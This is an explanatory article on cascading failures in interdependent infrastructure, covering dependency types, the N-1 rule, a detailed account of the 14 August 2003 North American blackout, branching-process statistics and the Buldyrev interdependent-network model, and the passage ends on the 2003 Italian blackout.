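# Cascading failures in interdependent infrastructure networks

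## Cascades, dependence and what counts as simultaneous

A cascading failure, or cascade, is a sequence of failures in which each one causes further failures or makes them more likely. Cascades occur in bridges, where a snapped rod shifts its load onto the next one, and in banking and computer networks. They also occur in infrastructure, meaning the systems that deliver electricity, gas, water, communications and transport. Some stay inside one system, as when a power line goes out of service, neighbouring lines take over the power it carried, and one of them overloads. Others spread from one system to another. For example, a loss of electricity can stop the pumps of a waterworks. Cascades have blacked out whole regions, including a large part of north-eastern North America in August 2003.

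Researchers began to study the links between infrastructures seriously around the turn of the century. Gillette, Fisher and colleagues, in *Analyzing Water/Wastewater Infrastructure Interdependencies*, credit a US presidential commission of the late 1990s with drawing attention to them, after it warned that information technology was linking the country's infrastructures in ways that might leave them more vulnerable than ever. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (2001), cited the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite and California's long power crisis as proof that the danger was real. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from their article.

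### Load, capacity and a cold village hall

A network is a set of components joined by links. In an electricity grid, the components are power stations, substations and towns, and the links are power lines. The load on a line is the power it carries at a given moment, and its capacity is the most it can carry safely.

Six electric heaters of one kilowatt each warm a village hall. The hall has three circuits with two heaters on each, so the load on every circuit is 2 kW. The capacity of each is 3.5 kW, and a breaker cuts the circuit off if the load goes above that. The breaker does the job of a protection relay, a device that disconnects equipment automatically when its measurements cross a set limit. (On a high-voltage line the relay does the measuring and triggers a separate, much larger switch.)

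A mouse gnaws through the cable of the first circuit. This is the initiating failure, and it comes from outside. Somebody then plugs the two heaters that lost power into the other circuits, one into each. Those circuits now carry 3 kW each, and nothing else fails.

Suppose instead that the hall had nine heaters, three to a circuit. The mouse damages the first circuit's cable, and somebody plugs the three cold heaters into the second circuit. Its load jumps to 6 kW and the breaker trips. Somebody then moves all nine heaters to the third circuit, and that trips too. The hall has lost all three circuits, though only the first was damaged. The breakers on the other two worked correctly, because they prevented the overloaded wiring from starting a fire in the wall.

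When a line in a power grid drops out, its power shifts immediately and automatically to the remaining lines, divided according to their electrical properties rather than their spare capacity. One line can therefore overload while another still has room, so a grid's total spare capacity is a poor predictor of whether it will withstand the loss.

Engineers disagree on how much the word "cascade" should cover. CIPedia's *Cascading Failure*, an entry in an online glossary of infrastructure protection, lists several definitions. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, counts only power lines and generating units that trip one after another because of excessive loading. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for grids, requires uncontrolled losses that nobody can stop from spreading beyond an area that studies had set in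 advance. For Rinaldi and his co-authors, a cascade has to reach a second infrastructure. The village hall would meet the Commission's definition on a small scale, but not Rinaldi's. The broad sense, in which each failure causes further ones or makes them more likely, covers all three definitions.

### Four kinds of dependence

One system depends on another when it needs the other's service. The link is a dependency if only one system needs the other, and an interdependency if both do. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly sort the links between infrastructures into four kinds, in passages that Penn State World Campus reprints for a course on health care systems.

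A physical link exists where one system needs a material product of another. For example, a railway delivers coal to a power station, which supplies electricity that the railway needs. A cyber link carries information. Grid operators monitor and control their equipment through computer systems called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), and railways also manage their wagons by computer. If the data stop, operators can lose control even when every wire and rail is intact.

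Geographic links come from nearness alone. Suppose a power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under a road bridge. The traffic, electricity and data don't affect one another, but damage to the bridge can interrupt all three. Logical links, the fourth kind, are those that don't fit the other three kinds, and human decisions play a large part in them. For example, when petrol is cheap, more holidaymakers drive and the roads become congested.

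The three authors call all four "interdependencies", which they define as two-way relationships in which the condition of each infrastructure either affects the condition of the other or is correlated with it. Their examples don't all fit this definition equally well. The two cables under the bridge don't depend on each other, so they satisfy only the part about correlation. Cheap petrol fills the roads with traffic, but the example includes no way for that traffic to affect the petrol supply. Only the railway and the power station plainly depend on each other.

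The distinction matters because a two-way need allows a failure to travel back to the system where it began. CIPedia's *Interdependency* cites two analyses of recorded incidents, by van Eeten and colleagues (2011) and Luiijf and Klaver (2021), which both found that mutual dependency hardly ever appeared and had a weak effect where it did. Mutual dependency can still exist in the equipment, as in the textbook loop that Gillette and colleagues describe, where waterworks need electricity for their pumps and power stations need water for steam and cooling. A failure may never get all the way round such a loop, probably because a storage tank, a backup generator or a repair crew stops it first.

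Links also differ in how much slack they leave. Gillette and colleagues contrast two links at the same waterworks. A plant that keeps a large stock of chlorine is loosely linked to the transport system that delivers it, so a short break in deliveries may have no effect. An electric pump is tightly linked to its power supply, so a power loss affects it immediately.

### Three ways for failures to come together

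The same team, which included Peerenboom, distinguishes three types of failure. In a cascading failure, a disruption in one infrastructure causes a disruption in a second. In an escalating failure, a disruption in one infrastructure worsens an independent disruption in another, often by slowing the repair. For example, a water pipeline that broke for an unrelated reason stays broken longer because a transport failure keeps parts and workers away. In a common-cause failure, one cause disrupts two or more infrastructures at the same time, without one disruption causing the other. Common-cause failures can also occur within a single system, for instance when a hundred relays have the same wrong setting.

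A single flood can produce all three kinds of failure. It might bring down a power line, break a water main and cover a road, which are common-cause failures. If the loss of power then stops the pumps at a waterworks the flood never reached, that is a cascade. Escalation occurs if the flooded road delays the crew sent to fix the main, so that the repair takes three days instead of one.

A log of the day would show four failures close together, but a reader could not tell from the times alone which caused which. Statisticians call failures correlated when they occur together more often than independent failures would. Correlation can come from a shared cause, a cascade or both, and the remedies differ. A second pumping station on the same flood plain is a good backup if a pump wears out, but it offers little protection against a flood, which could disable both stations.

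### The N-1 rule

Grid operators cannot prevent every initiating failure, such as a lightning strike on a line, so they run the grid in a way that ensures a single failure does little harm. Under the N-1 rule, a grid with N major components must always be able to withstand the loss of any one of them. Operators have to plan for that loss in advance because an overload can spread faster than they can react.

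Control-centre software therefore simulates losses in advance. It removes one line, generator or transformer from a model of the grid, recalculates the power flows, and raises an alarm if the loss would push another component over its limit. It then restores the component and removes the next. By the 1990s, testing a large grid this way required many thousands of cases, and testing every pair would have required millions, so engineers mostly test single losses and add a few pairs that they suspect from experience are dangerous. If one fault makes the relays disconnect a whole group of units, the group counts as a single loss. The tests normally exclude the destruction of an entire substation, which is considered too rare and too hard to predict.

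The village hall with six heaters obeys the rule. Write C for the capacity of each circuit and L for the total load. The hall can survive the loss of one circuit out of N if

L ≤ (N − 1) × C,

and with three circuits of 3.5 kW that means 6 ≤ 7. (The formula assumes that people can spread the heaters evenly, which is the luxury a grid lacks.) After the mouse's visit the hall is still warm and no breaker has tripped. But only two circuits remain, and the loss of either would put 6 kW on a cable that can take 3.5. The hall has stopped obeying the N-1 rule without anybody in it noticing a difference.

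Somebody now has to mend the cable, or else switch off three heaters so that one circuit could carry the rest. Grid operators are in the same position after every loss. The check they passed an hour ago no longer applies because the grid is weaker, and they have to make it able to survive the next loss. They raise the output of some power stations and lower that of others, or switch lines in and out. If that is not enough, they use load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Some utilities apply a stricter standard to critical areas such as city centres and plan for two losses at once.

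### What "simultaneous" means

After a power grid loses a component, it is vulnerable to a second failure until operators either repair the component or readjust the system so that it can survive another loss. The recovery time is the time they need to do whichever comes first. Two failures count as simultaneous if the second occurs within the recovery time of the first.

Two failures count as simultaneous if the second occurs before the system has recovered from the first, so the same interval can count differently in different systems. Suppose one line in a power grid fails at 14:00 and another at 14:20, and the operators need half an hour to readjust the grid after a failure. These failures are simultaneous because the grid is not yet ready for the second. Now suppose two links in a computer network fail at the same times. If the network reroutes traffic around the first dead link in ten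 seconds and the new route has spare capacity, the failures are separate events. If rerouting leaves the other links full, the network has not recovered, even though traffic is moving again.

A waterworks with a ten-day stock of chlorine can keep operating through a week-long road closure that stops deliveries. If a second week-long closure follows immediately, the chlorine will run out, but it would not if the closures were six months apart. The waterworks' recovery time therefore includes the time needed to refill the tank, which can be much longer than the time needed to reopen the road.

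Recovery time also varies. Gillette and colleagues describe a program, CI3, that simulates a repair many times with varying durations and produces a probability for each length of outage. An operator can then compare the result with the critical outage time, the point at which the consequences become very serious. The same approach works for pairs of failures. If the second failure comes a time t after the first, the probability that the two are simultaneous is the probability that recovery from the first takes longer than t. Escalating failures matter because they delay repairs, which can make two otherwise separate failures simultaneous without changing when either one starts.

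If mice cut one cable in the hall with six heaters in January and another in November, and an electrician visits after each cut, some heaters change sockets twice and nobody goes cold. If the mice cut both cables on the same evening, all six heaters end up plugged into the third circuit, which trips. Two cables are damaged in both cases, but in the second the hall also loses a healthy circuit and all its heat.

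If ten halls in ten villages each lose one cable, it makes almost no difference whether this happens on one night or over ten months, because no hall takes over another's load. The exception is that they share an electrician, so if all ten call on the same morning, the last waits longest. Long outages can be disproportionately harmful. As Gillette and colleagues observe, two days without service may not be simply twice as bad as one.

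Real infrastructure lies somewhere between the single hall and the ten. Its components share loads and repair crews and depend on one another's services, to degrees that vary from place to place. Many components can also fail together from a common cause, such as a storm, a wrong setting in thousands of identical devices, or a fault shared by every copy of one AI system. To see what difference simultaneity makes, we can compare two cases with the same initiating failures. In the first, they all happen within a single recovery time. In the second, they are spread over a year, and each happens after the system has recovered from the one before.

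## How overload spread through the grid on 14 August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight American states and the Canadian province of Ontario lost electricity, some of them for four days. The two governments set up the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force to investigate. For its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), investigators timed the failures, many to a tenth of a second, and checked much of the sequence against a computer model of the grid.

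The blackout began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. Its largest lines brought power in from the south and east at 345 kilovolts (kV), and smaller 138 kV lines ran alongside them and served the towns. At 15:00 FirstEnergy's customers were using about 12,080 megawatts (MW), a fifth of which came from outside the company's area. (One megawatt would run a thousand one-kilowatt heaters.) Two of the generating units that normally supported Cleveland were already out of service, and a third, Eastlake 5, had shut down at 13:31. The lines into the city were therefore carrying more power than usual, though still well within their limits.

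### The control room loses its alarms

Grid operators can't watch thousands of readings at once, so they rely on alarms to notice changes. Shortly after 14:14 the alarm program in FirstEnergy's control room stalled, and the company had no second alarm to report the failure. At 14:41 the computer running the program crashed. Its software, including the stalled program, moved automatically to a backup computer, which crashed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the first computer at 15:08, saw that it was running and believed they had fixed the problem. The alarms still weren't working, but the technicians didn't ask the operators about them.

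The rest of the system kept collecting correct measurements. An operator who knew about the fault could have slowly checked the screens by hand, but no operator realised anything was wrong with the computers until about 15:42. When a neighbouring utility, AEP, rang at 14:32 to ask about a line that had briefly disconnected, FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and did not pursue the matter.

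The Midwest ISO, which oversaw the reliability of the grid in FirstEnergy's region, should also have been watching. It had software to simulate the loss of each line in advance, as the N-1 rule requires. Around midday an analyst switched off the software's automatic five-minute schedule to fix an error and forgot to switch it back on. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40, but the model still showed a failed line in southern Ohio as in service, and the software produced no usable result until 15:41.

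### Three lines, three trees

Metal expands when it heats up, so a power line sags more when the weather is hot, when it carries more current, and when there is little wind to cool it. Engineers allow for this sag when they decide how high to hang the wires. They also give each line a normal rating for everyday use and an emergency rating that it can bear for a limited time, though FirstEnergy often set the two at the same level. These precautions don't prevent contact if a tree has grown into the space below the line.

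| 345 kV line | Disconnected at | Load, as a share of emergency rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harding–Chamberlin | 15:05:41 | 44% | Touched a tree |
| Hanna–Juniper | 15:32:03 | 88% | Touched a tree |
| Star–South Canton | 15:41:35 | 93% | Touched a tree |
| Sammis–Star | 16:05:57 | about 120% | Relay tripped without a fault |

When Harding–Chamberlin failed, its power moved to the other lines into Cleveland, and Hanna–Juniper picked up the most. According to the investigators' simulation, every line was still within its normal rating. Then Hanna–Juniper hit a tree and failed too, as a crew cutting trees nearby watched. The load on Star–South Canton jumped from 82% to 120% of its normal rating and stayed there for about ten minutes, until that line also hit a tree.

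These three failures were partly a cascade and partly a common-cause failure. The shared cause was overgrown trees, which FirstEnergy cut on a five-year cycle, as many utilities did. Star–South Canton had already touched its tree at 14:27, before any of the other lines in the table had failed. It was carrying less than 55% of its emergency rating, so it didn't need extra load to cause a short circuit. The line returned to service automatically that time. But each line's loss also heated the remaining lines, which made them sag closer to the branches. The Task Force blamed the height of the trees and said the extra sag may have contributed.

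After the first line failed, the grid around Cleveland no longer met the N-1 rule, and the operating standards gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to make it secure again. The second line failed after 26 minutes and 22 seconds. The two failures were effectively simultaneous because the grid had not begun to recover from the first. The alarms were dead, so the operators did not know about the loss and could not respond to it. The alarm failure did not bring down any lines, but it extended the recovery time indefinitely.

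Even a fully informed control room might still have been responding when the Hanna–Juniper line failed, and the tree that the line touched would still have been there. AEP's operators spotted the overload on the Star–South Canton line, and at 15:35 they asked the neighbouring grid organisation, PJM, to arrange a 350 MW cut in the power that companies were trading across the area. Such cuts usually take 30 to 60 minutes to have an effect, and the Star–South Canton line failed six minutes after the request. The investigators calculated that the cut would have achieved very little, because most of the power on that line was going to customers in northern Ohio.

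### A relay that could not tell overload from a fault

After three large lines failed, their power shifted to the 138 kV network. From 15:39 these smaller lines began to overheat and sag into objects below them, such as trees and local power lines. A faulty circuit breaker at one Akron substation disconnected five more at 15:59. Sixteen of the 138 kV lines eventually failed, and customers using about 600 MW in and around Akron lost power. The line from Dale to West Canton carried 160 to 180% of its normal rating for about twenty minutes before it failed at 16:05:55, and the Sammis–Star line disconnected two seconds later.

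Sammis–Star had touched nothing. To see why it tripped, we need to know how its relay looked for short circuits. It measured the voltage on the line and the current through it, and divided one by the other:

apparent impedance = voltage ÷ current.

In a short circuit, the current soars and the voltage drops, so the ratio of voltage to current is low. The ratio is lower when the fault is closer to the relay, because there is less wire between them to limit the current. The relay can therefore use this ratio both to detect a fault and to estimate how far away it is.

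Engineers divide the distance a relay monitors into three zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line, and a fault there makes the relay trip immediately. Zone 2 extends slightly past the far end of the line, and the relay trips after a short delay. Zone 3 reaches well beyond the line, and the relay usually waits a second or two before tripping. Zone 3 is a backup in case closer equipment fails to clear a distant fault.

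Zone 3 reaches furthest, so it responds to the highest values of apparent impedance, which are the closest to those on a heavily loaded line. Just before Sammis–Star tripped, its current was at 120% of the rated level, and the voltage at the Star substation had fallen to 90.8% of normal. The apparent impedance was therefore about 76% (0.908 / 1.20) of its value at normal voltage and rated current, which was low enough to register as a distant fault. The relay operated as set and disconnected the last large route into northern Ohio from the south-east.

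Another thirteen important lines tripped in the same way over the next five minutes. Some of the relays were zone 2 devices in Michigan, which their owners had set to reach as far as a zone 3 and to act without the usual delay. The investigators judged that these relays greatly widened and sped up the blackout but didn't cause it. Without them, each overloaded line might have lasted another 20 or 30 minutes before it sagged into something, as Dale–West Canton had. That might have given people time to act, though nobody can say how long each line would have held.

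### Seven minutes

For the first three minutes after Sammis–Star tripped, the grid stabilized after each new loss. Power shifted to other routes, and the voltage dropped a little and then held. That changed at about 16:09, when two more large lines failed in Ohio and cut the routes from the south and west. Cleveland and Toledo then drew much of their power through Michigan. At 16:10:36 the Michigan lines began to trip, and within about two seconds Detroit had lost its connections to the west and north. At 16:10:38.6 the last 345 kV line from Cleveland to Pennsylvania tripped.

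Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit, around the western half of Lake Erie, were still using a great deal of electricity. The only large route left to supply them ran the long way round the lake, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. Within a second, 3,700 MW was flowing from Ontario into Michigan. Then the lines between Detroit and Toledo tripped, cutting off the demand from Ohio, and by 16:10:40 the flow had reversed to 2,100 MW from Michigan into Ontario. Swings like this lower the voltage and raise the current on the lines in their path, so relays in several states disconnected those lines too. By 16:10:45 the north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid.

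A piece of grid that has separated in this way is called an island, and it has to produce as much power as it uses. Any imbalance changes its frequency. Generators in North America normally turn in step at 60 cycles per second (60 hertz), but they slow down when customers use more power than is supplied and speed up when customers use less. The new north-eastern island had been importing power and was now short of it. When the frequency fell to about 59.3 hertz, automatic load shedding began. It disconnected roughly 25,000 MW of demand across the region, including more than 10,000 MW in New York and 7,800 MW in Ontario.

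The grid might have kept running if the generators had stayed connected. But large generators are expensive, and abnormal frequency or voltage can wreck them, so they have their own protective relays that shut them down. Only 29 units shut down between the loss of the Sammis–Star line and the power surge around Lake Erie. Another 50 did so in the next seven seconds, while the north-east was separating from the rest of the grid, and 431 after that. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had stopped.

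Some generators had disconnected too readily. Their owners had set certain relays to trip when the voltage fell to 90% of normal or even earlier, although an electric motor keeps running down to about 70%. Nobody had coordinated the generators' settings with those of the automatic load-shedding equipment, so in places generators disconnected while that equipment was still cutting off customers to keep them running. The investigators never fully explained the losses because they received no useful information about why 40% of the units had tripped.

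### Where the blackout stopped

Nobody stopped it. No operator ordered the separation, and the blackout ended along boundaries that the wires and relays produced between them.

A disturbance weakens with distance, so relays farther from Ohio measured smaller swings, until the swings were too small to trip a line. It weakens faster where many high-voltage lines can share the surge. The cascade had spread through the parts of Ohio and Michigan with the fewest lines, but it did not get far into Pennsylvania's dense 500 kV network or AEP's 765 kV network.

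Long lines with few connections also helped contain the cascade. Relays on these lines are more sensitive to a passing surge, and two lines of 177 and 207 miles between Pennsylvania and New York tripped almost at once. This left New York with fewer routes for power but protected most of Pennsylvania. Québec was almost unaffected because its links with its neighbours use direct current, which doesn't pass on swings in frequency.

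Within the separated area, each island's survival depended on the balance between its generation and its load. Most of New England and the Canadian Maritime provinces had been exporting a little power, so their generation nearly matched their load after the separation and they stayed supplied. New York City's island had been importing power and collapsed even after the local utility disconnected over 40% of its load. Western New York kept the large hydroelectric plants at Niagara and on the St Lawrence and briefly had far too much power. Its frequency rose to 63.4 hertz, which tripped five nuclear units, but the island stayed energized with about half its original load. Engineers later used it to restart much of New York and Ontario.

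### The load that nobody shed

The Task Force concluded that FirstEnergy could have averted the blackout by disconnecting 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57. That is about an eighth of what its customers were using, and 2.4% of the 61,800 MW eventually lost. In the simulation, disconnecting this load raises the voltage at Star from 90.8% to 95.9% and lowers the current on Sammis–Star from 120% to 101% of its rating. The relay divides voltage by current, so with these figures the apparent impedance rises by about a quarter, from 0.76 to 0.95 of its value at full voltage and rated current. The line would then have looked much less like one with a fault.

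The same investigators also wrote that by 15:46 it may already have been too late for even a large cut to make a difference. The two statements seem to conflict, but the first may describe what would have been enough electrically and the second what people could still have done. FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding triggered by low voltage, and it had to send staff out to the switches to disconnect most of its customers. Each line failure also increased the amount it needed to shed. A smaller cut made earlier would probably have been easier. According to the model, shedding 500 to 1,000 MW before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service, though it might not have kept the Star–South Canton line from touching a tree.

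Events on two days in July 1996 suggest that manual load shedding can stop a disturbance from spreading. On 2 July a line in Idaho sagged into a tree, a relay wrongly disconnected the line next to it, and two million people in western North America lost power. Similar conditions and faults occurred the next day, but an operator shed load by hand when the voltage began to collapse around Boise, and the disturbance went no further. The evidence is limited to this one pair of days, and the operator on 3 July presumably knew what had happened the day before.

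### How far a failure usually spreads

Other large blackouts have begun in much the same way. On 10 August 1996 two lightly loaded lines in the American north-west sagged into trees, and for the next hour the operators didn't know their grid was insecure. A third line then hit a tree, and 7.5 million people lost power. After comparing 2003 with seven earlier disturbances, the Task Force judged that power systems can withstand one or two failures but are vulnerable to several unless operators readjust them between failures.

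Investigators write long reports about disasters like the blackout of 14 August 2003, but rarely about a line failure that causes no others. To find out how failures usually spread, we need records of these ordinary failures too.

Engineers often analyse such records with a branching process, a model that Victorian mathematicians used to study how family surnames die out. It starts with one or more initial failures, which form the first generation. Each causes a random number of further failures (none, one or several), and these form the second generation, which may cause a third. The propagation rate, written λ, is the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If λ stays the same throughout, a single initial failure leads on average to a total of

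1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − λ)

failures, provided λ is below 1. A rate of 0.5 gives a total of two, and a rate of 0.9 gives ten. At 1 or above the sum has no limit, and a cascade can grow until it runs out of components.

Ian Dobson, an electrical engineer at Iowa State University, has fitted this model to utility records with several colleagues. Ren and Dobson (2008), in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, estimated the rate from nine years of failures on about 200 lines and used it to predict the total number of lines a cascade would disconnect. Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, found predictions of this kind consistent with the recorded totals. Dobson, Kim and Wierzbicki (2010), in *Testing Branching Process Estimators of Cascading Failure with Data from a Simulation*, explain that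 the method can predict the whole distribution of totals from just the average number of initial failures and the average propagation.

A larger set of records came from one North American utility, over 14 years from January 1999. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2016), in *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, sorted its 10,942 automatic line outages by time. If more than a minute passed between one outage and the next, they started a new generation, and if an hour or more passed, they started a new cascade. This produced 6,687 cascades, of which 84% never got beyond the first generation. (They count a single failure that leads to nothing as a cascade of one generation.)

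These counts put the propagation rate, the average number of later outages per outage, between 0.22 and 0.39. Every cascade has at least one initial outage, so at most 10,942 − 6,687 = 4,255 outages came later, or 0.39 per outage. The records also contain 2,426 later generations with at least one outage each, which gives the minimum of 0.22. At these rates, one initial failure leads to an average total of about 1.3 to 1.6 failures, including itself, so on an ordinary day a line failure usually leads to no others.

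A cascade that has started to spread is much more likely to continue than one that hasn't. Only 16% of first generations led to a second, but 55% of later generations (1,328 of 2,426) led to another. If the rate stayed at the average of 0.39 and the number of further failures followed a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent events, a single failure would grow to 20 or more about once in 20,000 times. With a rate of 1, it would do so about 18% of the time. For a tree contact in Ohio to lead to a blackout in New York, the rate has to rise as the cascade goes on. Dobson (2012), in *Estimating the Propagation and Extent of Cascading Line Outages From Utility Data*, therefore studied how the total number of failures depends on propagation at successive stages.

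There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. First, the method groups outages by time, not cause, so a storm that brings down one line after another counts as a cascade even if none of the lines affected the others. Long runs of outages may therefore be due as much to bad weather as to a weakened grid. Also, in 23% of the steps from one generation to the next, the line that failed had just come back into service. Second, a basic branching process treats the effects of each failure as independent of the other failures, but in Ohio no line exceeded its normal rating until two had failed, and then one was suddenly at 120%.

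The records also show that failures often skip neighbouring lines. In 60% of the steps, the next outage was on a different line that shared no substation with the previous one, and half the steps covered more than 100 miles.

### Rare and very large

The size of a blackout is usually measured by the load that customers lose. In *Opportunities and challenges for probabilistic models of cascading line outages*, Dobson (2019) plotted the blackouts in the western North American grid from 1984 to 2006 on logarithmic scales. The chance that a blackout exceeds a given size falls along a line with a slope of about −1, so about one in ten blackouts above 1,000 MW also exceeds 10,000 MW. If blackout sizes followed an exponential distribution averaging 1,000 MW, only about one in 8,000 would. Statisticians call a distribution like Dobson's heavy-tailed.

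Dobson concludes that large blackouts carry more risk (probability multiplied by cost) than medium-sized ones. But if the slope is exactly −1 and cost is proportional to the megawatts lost, blackouts between 1,000 and 10,000 MW would do as much damage in the long run as those between 10,000 and 100,000 MW. At that slope, the larger ones do more damage only if cost rises faster than the megawatts lost. This is plausible, since a blackout that covers several states can also take longer to repair.

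The Task Force reported a similar pattern for all of North America between 1984 and 1997, with more very large outages than a normal distribution would predict. The two results are not independent, because both use North American Electric Reliability Council records from overlapping years. Widespread bad weather also caused some of the outages in the North American data. We would expect a heavy tail if failures sometimes set off long cascades, but hurricanes and ice storms can produce one too.

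## Two networks that depend on each other, in theory and under test

A branching process follows failures from line to line inside one power grid, but it leaves out the other systems the grid depends on, such as the communication network that carries its operators' commands. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modelled two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations controlled by computers and the computers that run on their electricity. They found that two such networks can collapse suddenly after damage that either network could withstand on its own. *Nature* published the work in 2010, and many later models of linked infrastructure build on it.

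The result is a piece of mathematics about idealized networks. Engineers have disputed whether real grids behave that way.

### Six villages in a valley

Suppose six villages, numbered 1 to 6, each have an electricity substation and a telephone exchange. An exchange stops without electricity, and a substation stops without instructions, which arrive by telephone. The power line connects the villages in the order 1–2–3–4–5–6, and the telephone cable connects them in the order 5–1–4–6–3–2. A substation or exchange works only while it is connected to the largest group left in its own network.

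Lightning destroys the substation in village 2. Substation 1 is cut off from the others and stops. Exchanges 1 and 2 lose electricity, and without exchange 1 the telephone cable no longer reaches exchange 5. Substation 5 stops because nobody can send it instructions, which cuts off substation 6. Exchange 6 then loses power, which breaks the only link between exchanges 3 and 4. No two villages are still connected in both networks, so the whole valley has failed.

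The failure spread only because the two networks depended on each other and followed different routes. If the substations could have run without instructions, the same lightning would have cut electricity only to villages 1 and 2. The damage would also have stopped there if the telephone cable had followed the power line, because the failed exchanges would all have been at one end of the valley.

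Buldyrev and his co-authors gave each network a very large number of nodes (the substations or exchanges) and let chance decide which nodes a link joins. Each node in network A has one partner in network B, and neither works without the other. The cascade then runs as follows:

1. Remove a random share 1 − p of the nodes in A, so that a share p survives, and remove their partners in B.
2. Delete every node in A that is cut off from A's largest cluster, and delete its partner in B.
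3. Delete every node in B that is cut off from B's largest cluster, and delete its partner in A.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing more to delete.

The surviving nodes form the mutual giant component, the large set of nodes still connected in both networks. In the model, only these nodes count as working.

### Where the threshold comes from

Let k be the average number of links a node has within its own network, and let S be the share of all nodes that still work when the cascade ends. A randomly chosen node then has kS links to working nodes on average. In a randomly wired network, the number of these links follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance that a node has none is e^(−kS), where e is about 2.718.

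In a single network, a node works if it survived the initial removal, which has probability p, and if at least one link joins it to a working node:

S = p × (1 − e^(−kS)).

With two networks, the node needs such a link in A and its partner needs one in B. The two networks are wired independently, so the probabilities multiply:

S = p × (1 − e^(−kS))².

Buldyrev and colleagues reach this equation by a longer route that also covers other kinds of network. To find the threshold, write m for kS, the average number of links from a node to working nodes, and rearrange:

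one network: kp = m ÷ (1 − e^(−m))

two networks: kp = m ÷ (1 − e^(−m))².

The initial damage fixes kp, and the cascade can stop only at a value of m that satisfies the equation.

| m | kp, one network | kp, two networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 11.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 3.23 |
| 1.0 | 1.58 | 2.50 |
| 1.26 | 1.76 | 2.46 |
| 2.0 | 2.31 | 2.68 |
| 3.0 | 3.16 | 3.32 |

In the column for one network, kp falls steadily towards 1 as m falls towards zero. A single network therefore keeps a working cluster, perhaps a tiny one, as long as p is above 1/k. In the column for two networks, kp never falls below 2.4554. It reaches that minimum at m = 1.2564, where e^m = 1 + 2m, and then rises again. If p is below 2.4554/k, no positive value of m satisfies the equation and nothing is left working. (The preprint's abstract misprints the constant as 2.445.)

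If each node has four links on average, a single network keeps a working cluster until p, the fraction of nodes that survive the initial removal, falls to 0.25, a loss of 75%. Two interdependent networks collapse when p falls below 0.614, a random loss of about 39%. When 65% of the nodes survive the initial removal, about 46% still work at the end, but when 60% survive it, none work at the end.

The paper's warning that losing a small fraction of nodes can destroy both networks applies to sparser networks than those that collapse after a 39% loss. With 2.5 links per node, the threshold is 0.982, so losing 2% of nodes is enough.

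### Why the collapse is sudden

With four links per node, the share of nodes that still work drops from about 31% to zero as p falls below the threshold, and the model has no stable state in between.

In two interdependent networks, a node keeps working only if it and its partner each have a link to the working cluster. When the cluster is small, the chance that a node has such a link is roughly proportional to the cluster's size. In a single network, halving the cluster halves that chance, so a small cluster can persist. In two networks, halving the cluster cuts the chance that both partners have links to a quarter. Once the cluster is small, each round of failures therefore removes a larger share of what remains than the round before.

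The table shows the model's steps for k = 4. Each pass deletes the cut-off nodes from one of the two networks, and the percentages are the shares of all nodes that still work.

| Pass | p = 0.65 | p = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 53% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% |
| 3 | 48% | 39% |
| 5 | 47% | 34% |
| 8 | 46% | 30% |
| 11 | 46% | 25% |
| 13 | 46% | 18% |
| 14 | 46% | 11% |
| 15 | 46% | 0% |

After the first pass, the two cases are six points apart. Between passes 5 and 10, the second case loses only about one and a half points per pass, so the cascade could appear to be dying out. Then the losses grow again until nothing is left. Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* that a small intervention during this slow stage might stop the cascade before the final drop.

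These figures are for networks so large that chance averages out. Buldyrev and his co-authors also simulated pairs of networks with 128,000 nodes each, all at the same value of p, just below the threshold. Some runs ended with a large working cluster and others with none.

### Hubs and partial dependence

In many networks a few nodes, called hubs, have far more links than the rest. Hubs protect a single network against random failures because they hold the other nodes together and are seldom among the nodes that fail. In some of these networks, the main cluster survives until almost every node has failed.

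In the two-network model, hubs lose this advantage. The model pairs nodes at random, so a hub's partner is usually a node with few links. If that partner is cut off, the hub fails too, however many links it has. For a given average number of links, a network with larger hubs must also have more nodes with few links, and these are the easiest to cut off. In simulations with an average of four links per node, the networks whose nodes varied most in their number of links collapsed after the least damage.

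Real networks rarely depend on each other at every node. An exchange with its own generator can do without the local substation. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, a 2010 review by Havlin, Araújo, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, reports that the collapse is still sudden if most nodes in both networks depend on a partner. If few do, the working cluster shrinks smoothly to nothing, as it does in a single network. The likely reason is that an independent node needs only one link to the working cluster instead of two, so a small cluster can persist again.

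Partly dependent networks can also take more damage. The review shows two simulated pairs close to their thresholds, with 2.5 links per node in every network. In one pair, 70% of the nodes in A and 60% in B needed a partner, and the pair collapsed abruptly at a p of about 0.75. In the other pair, the shares were 20% and 75%, and the working cluster shrank gradually to nothing at about 0.61. By the formulas above, a fully interdependent pair would collapse at 0.98 and a single network at 0.40.

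### What happened in Italy

Havlin and colleagues present a national blackout in Italy on 28 September 2003 as a real case of their cascade, and attribute it to the coupling between the power and communication networks. Their map of Italy shows a run of the model rather than the recorded sequence of failures. In the model, each computer server depends on the nearest power station. One failed station shuts down four servers, three more servers lose contact with the rest, further power stations fail, and eventually more than half of the system fails.

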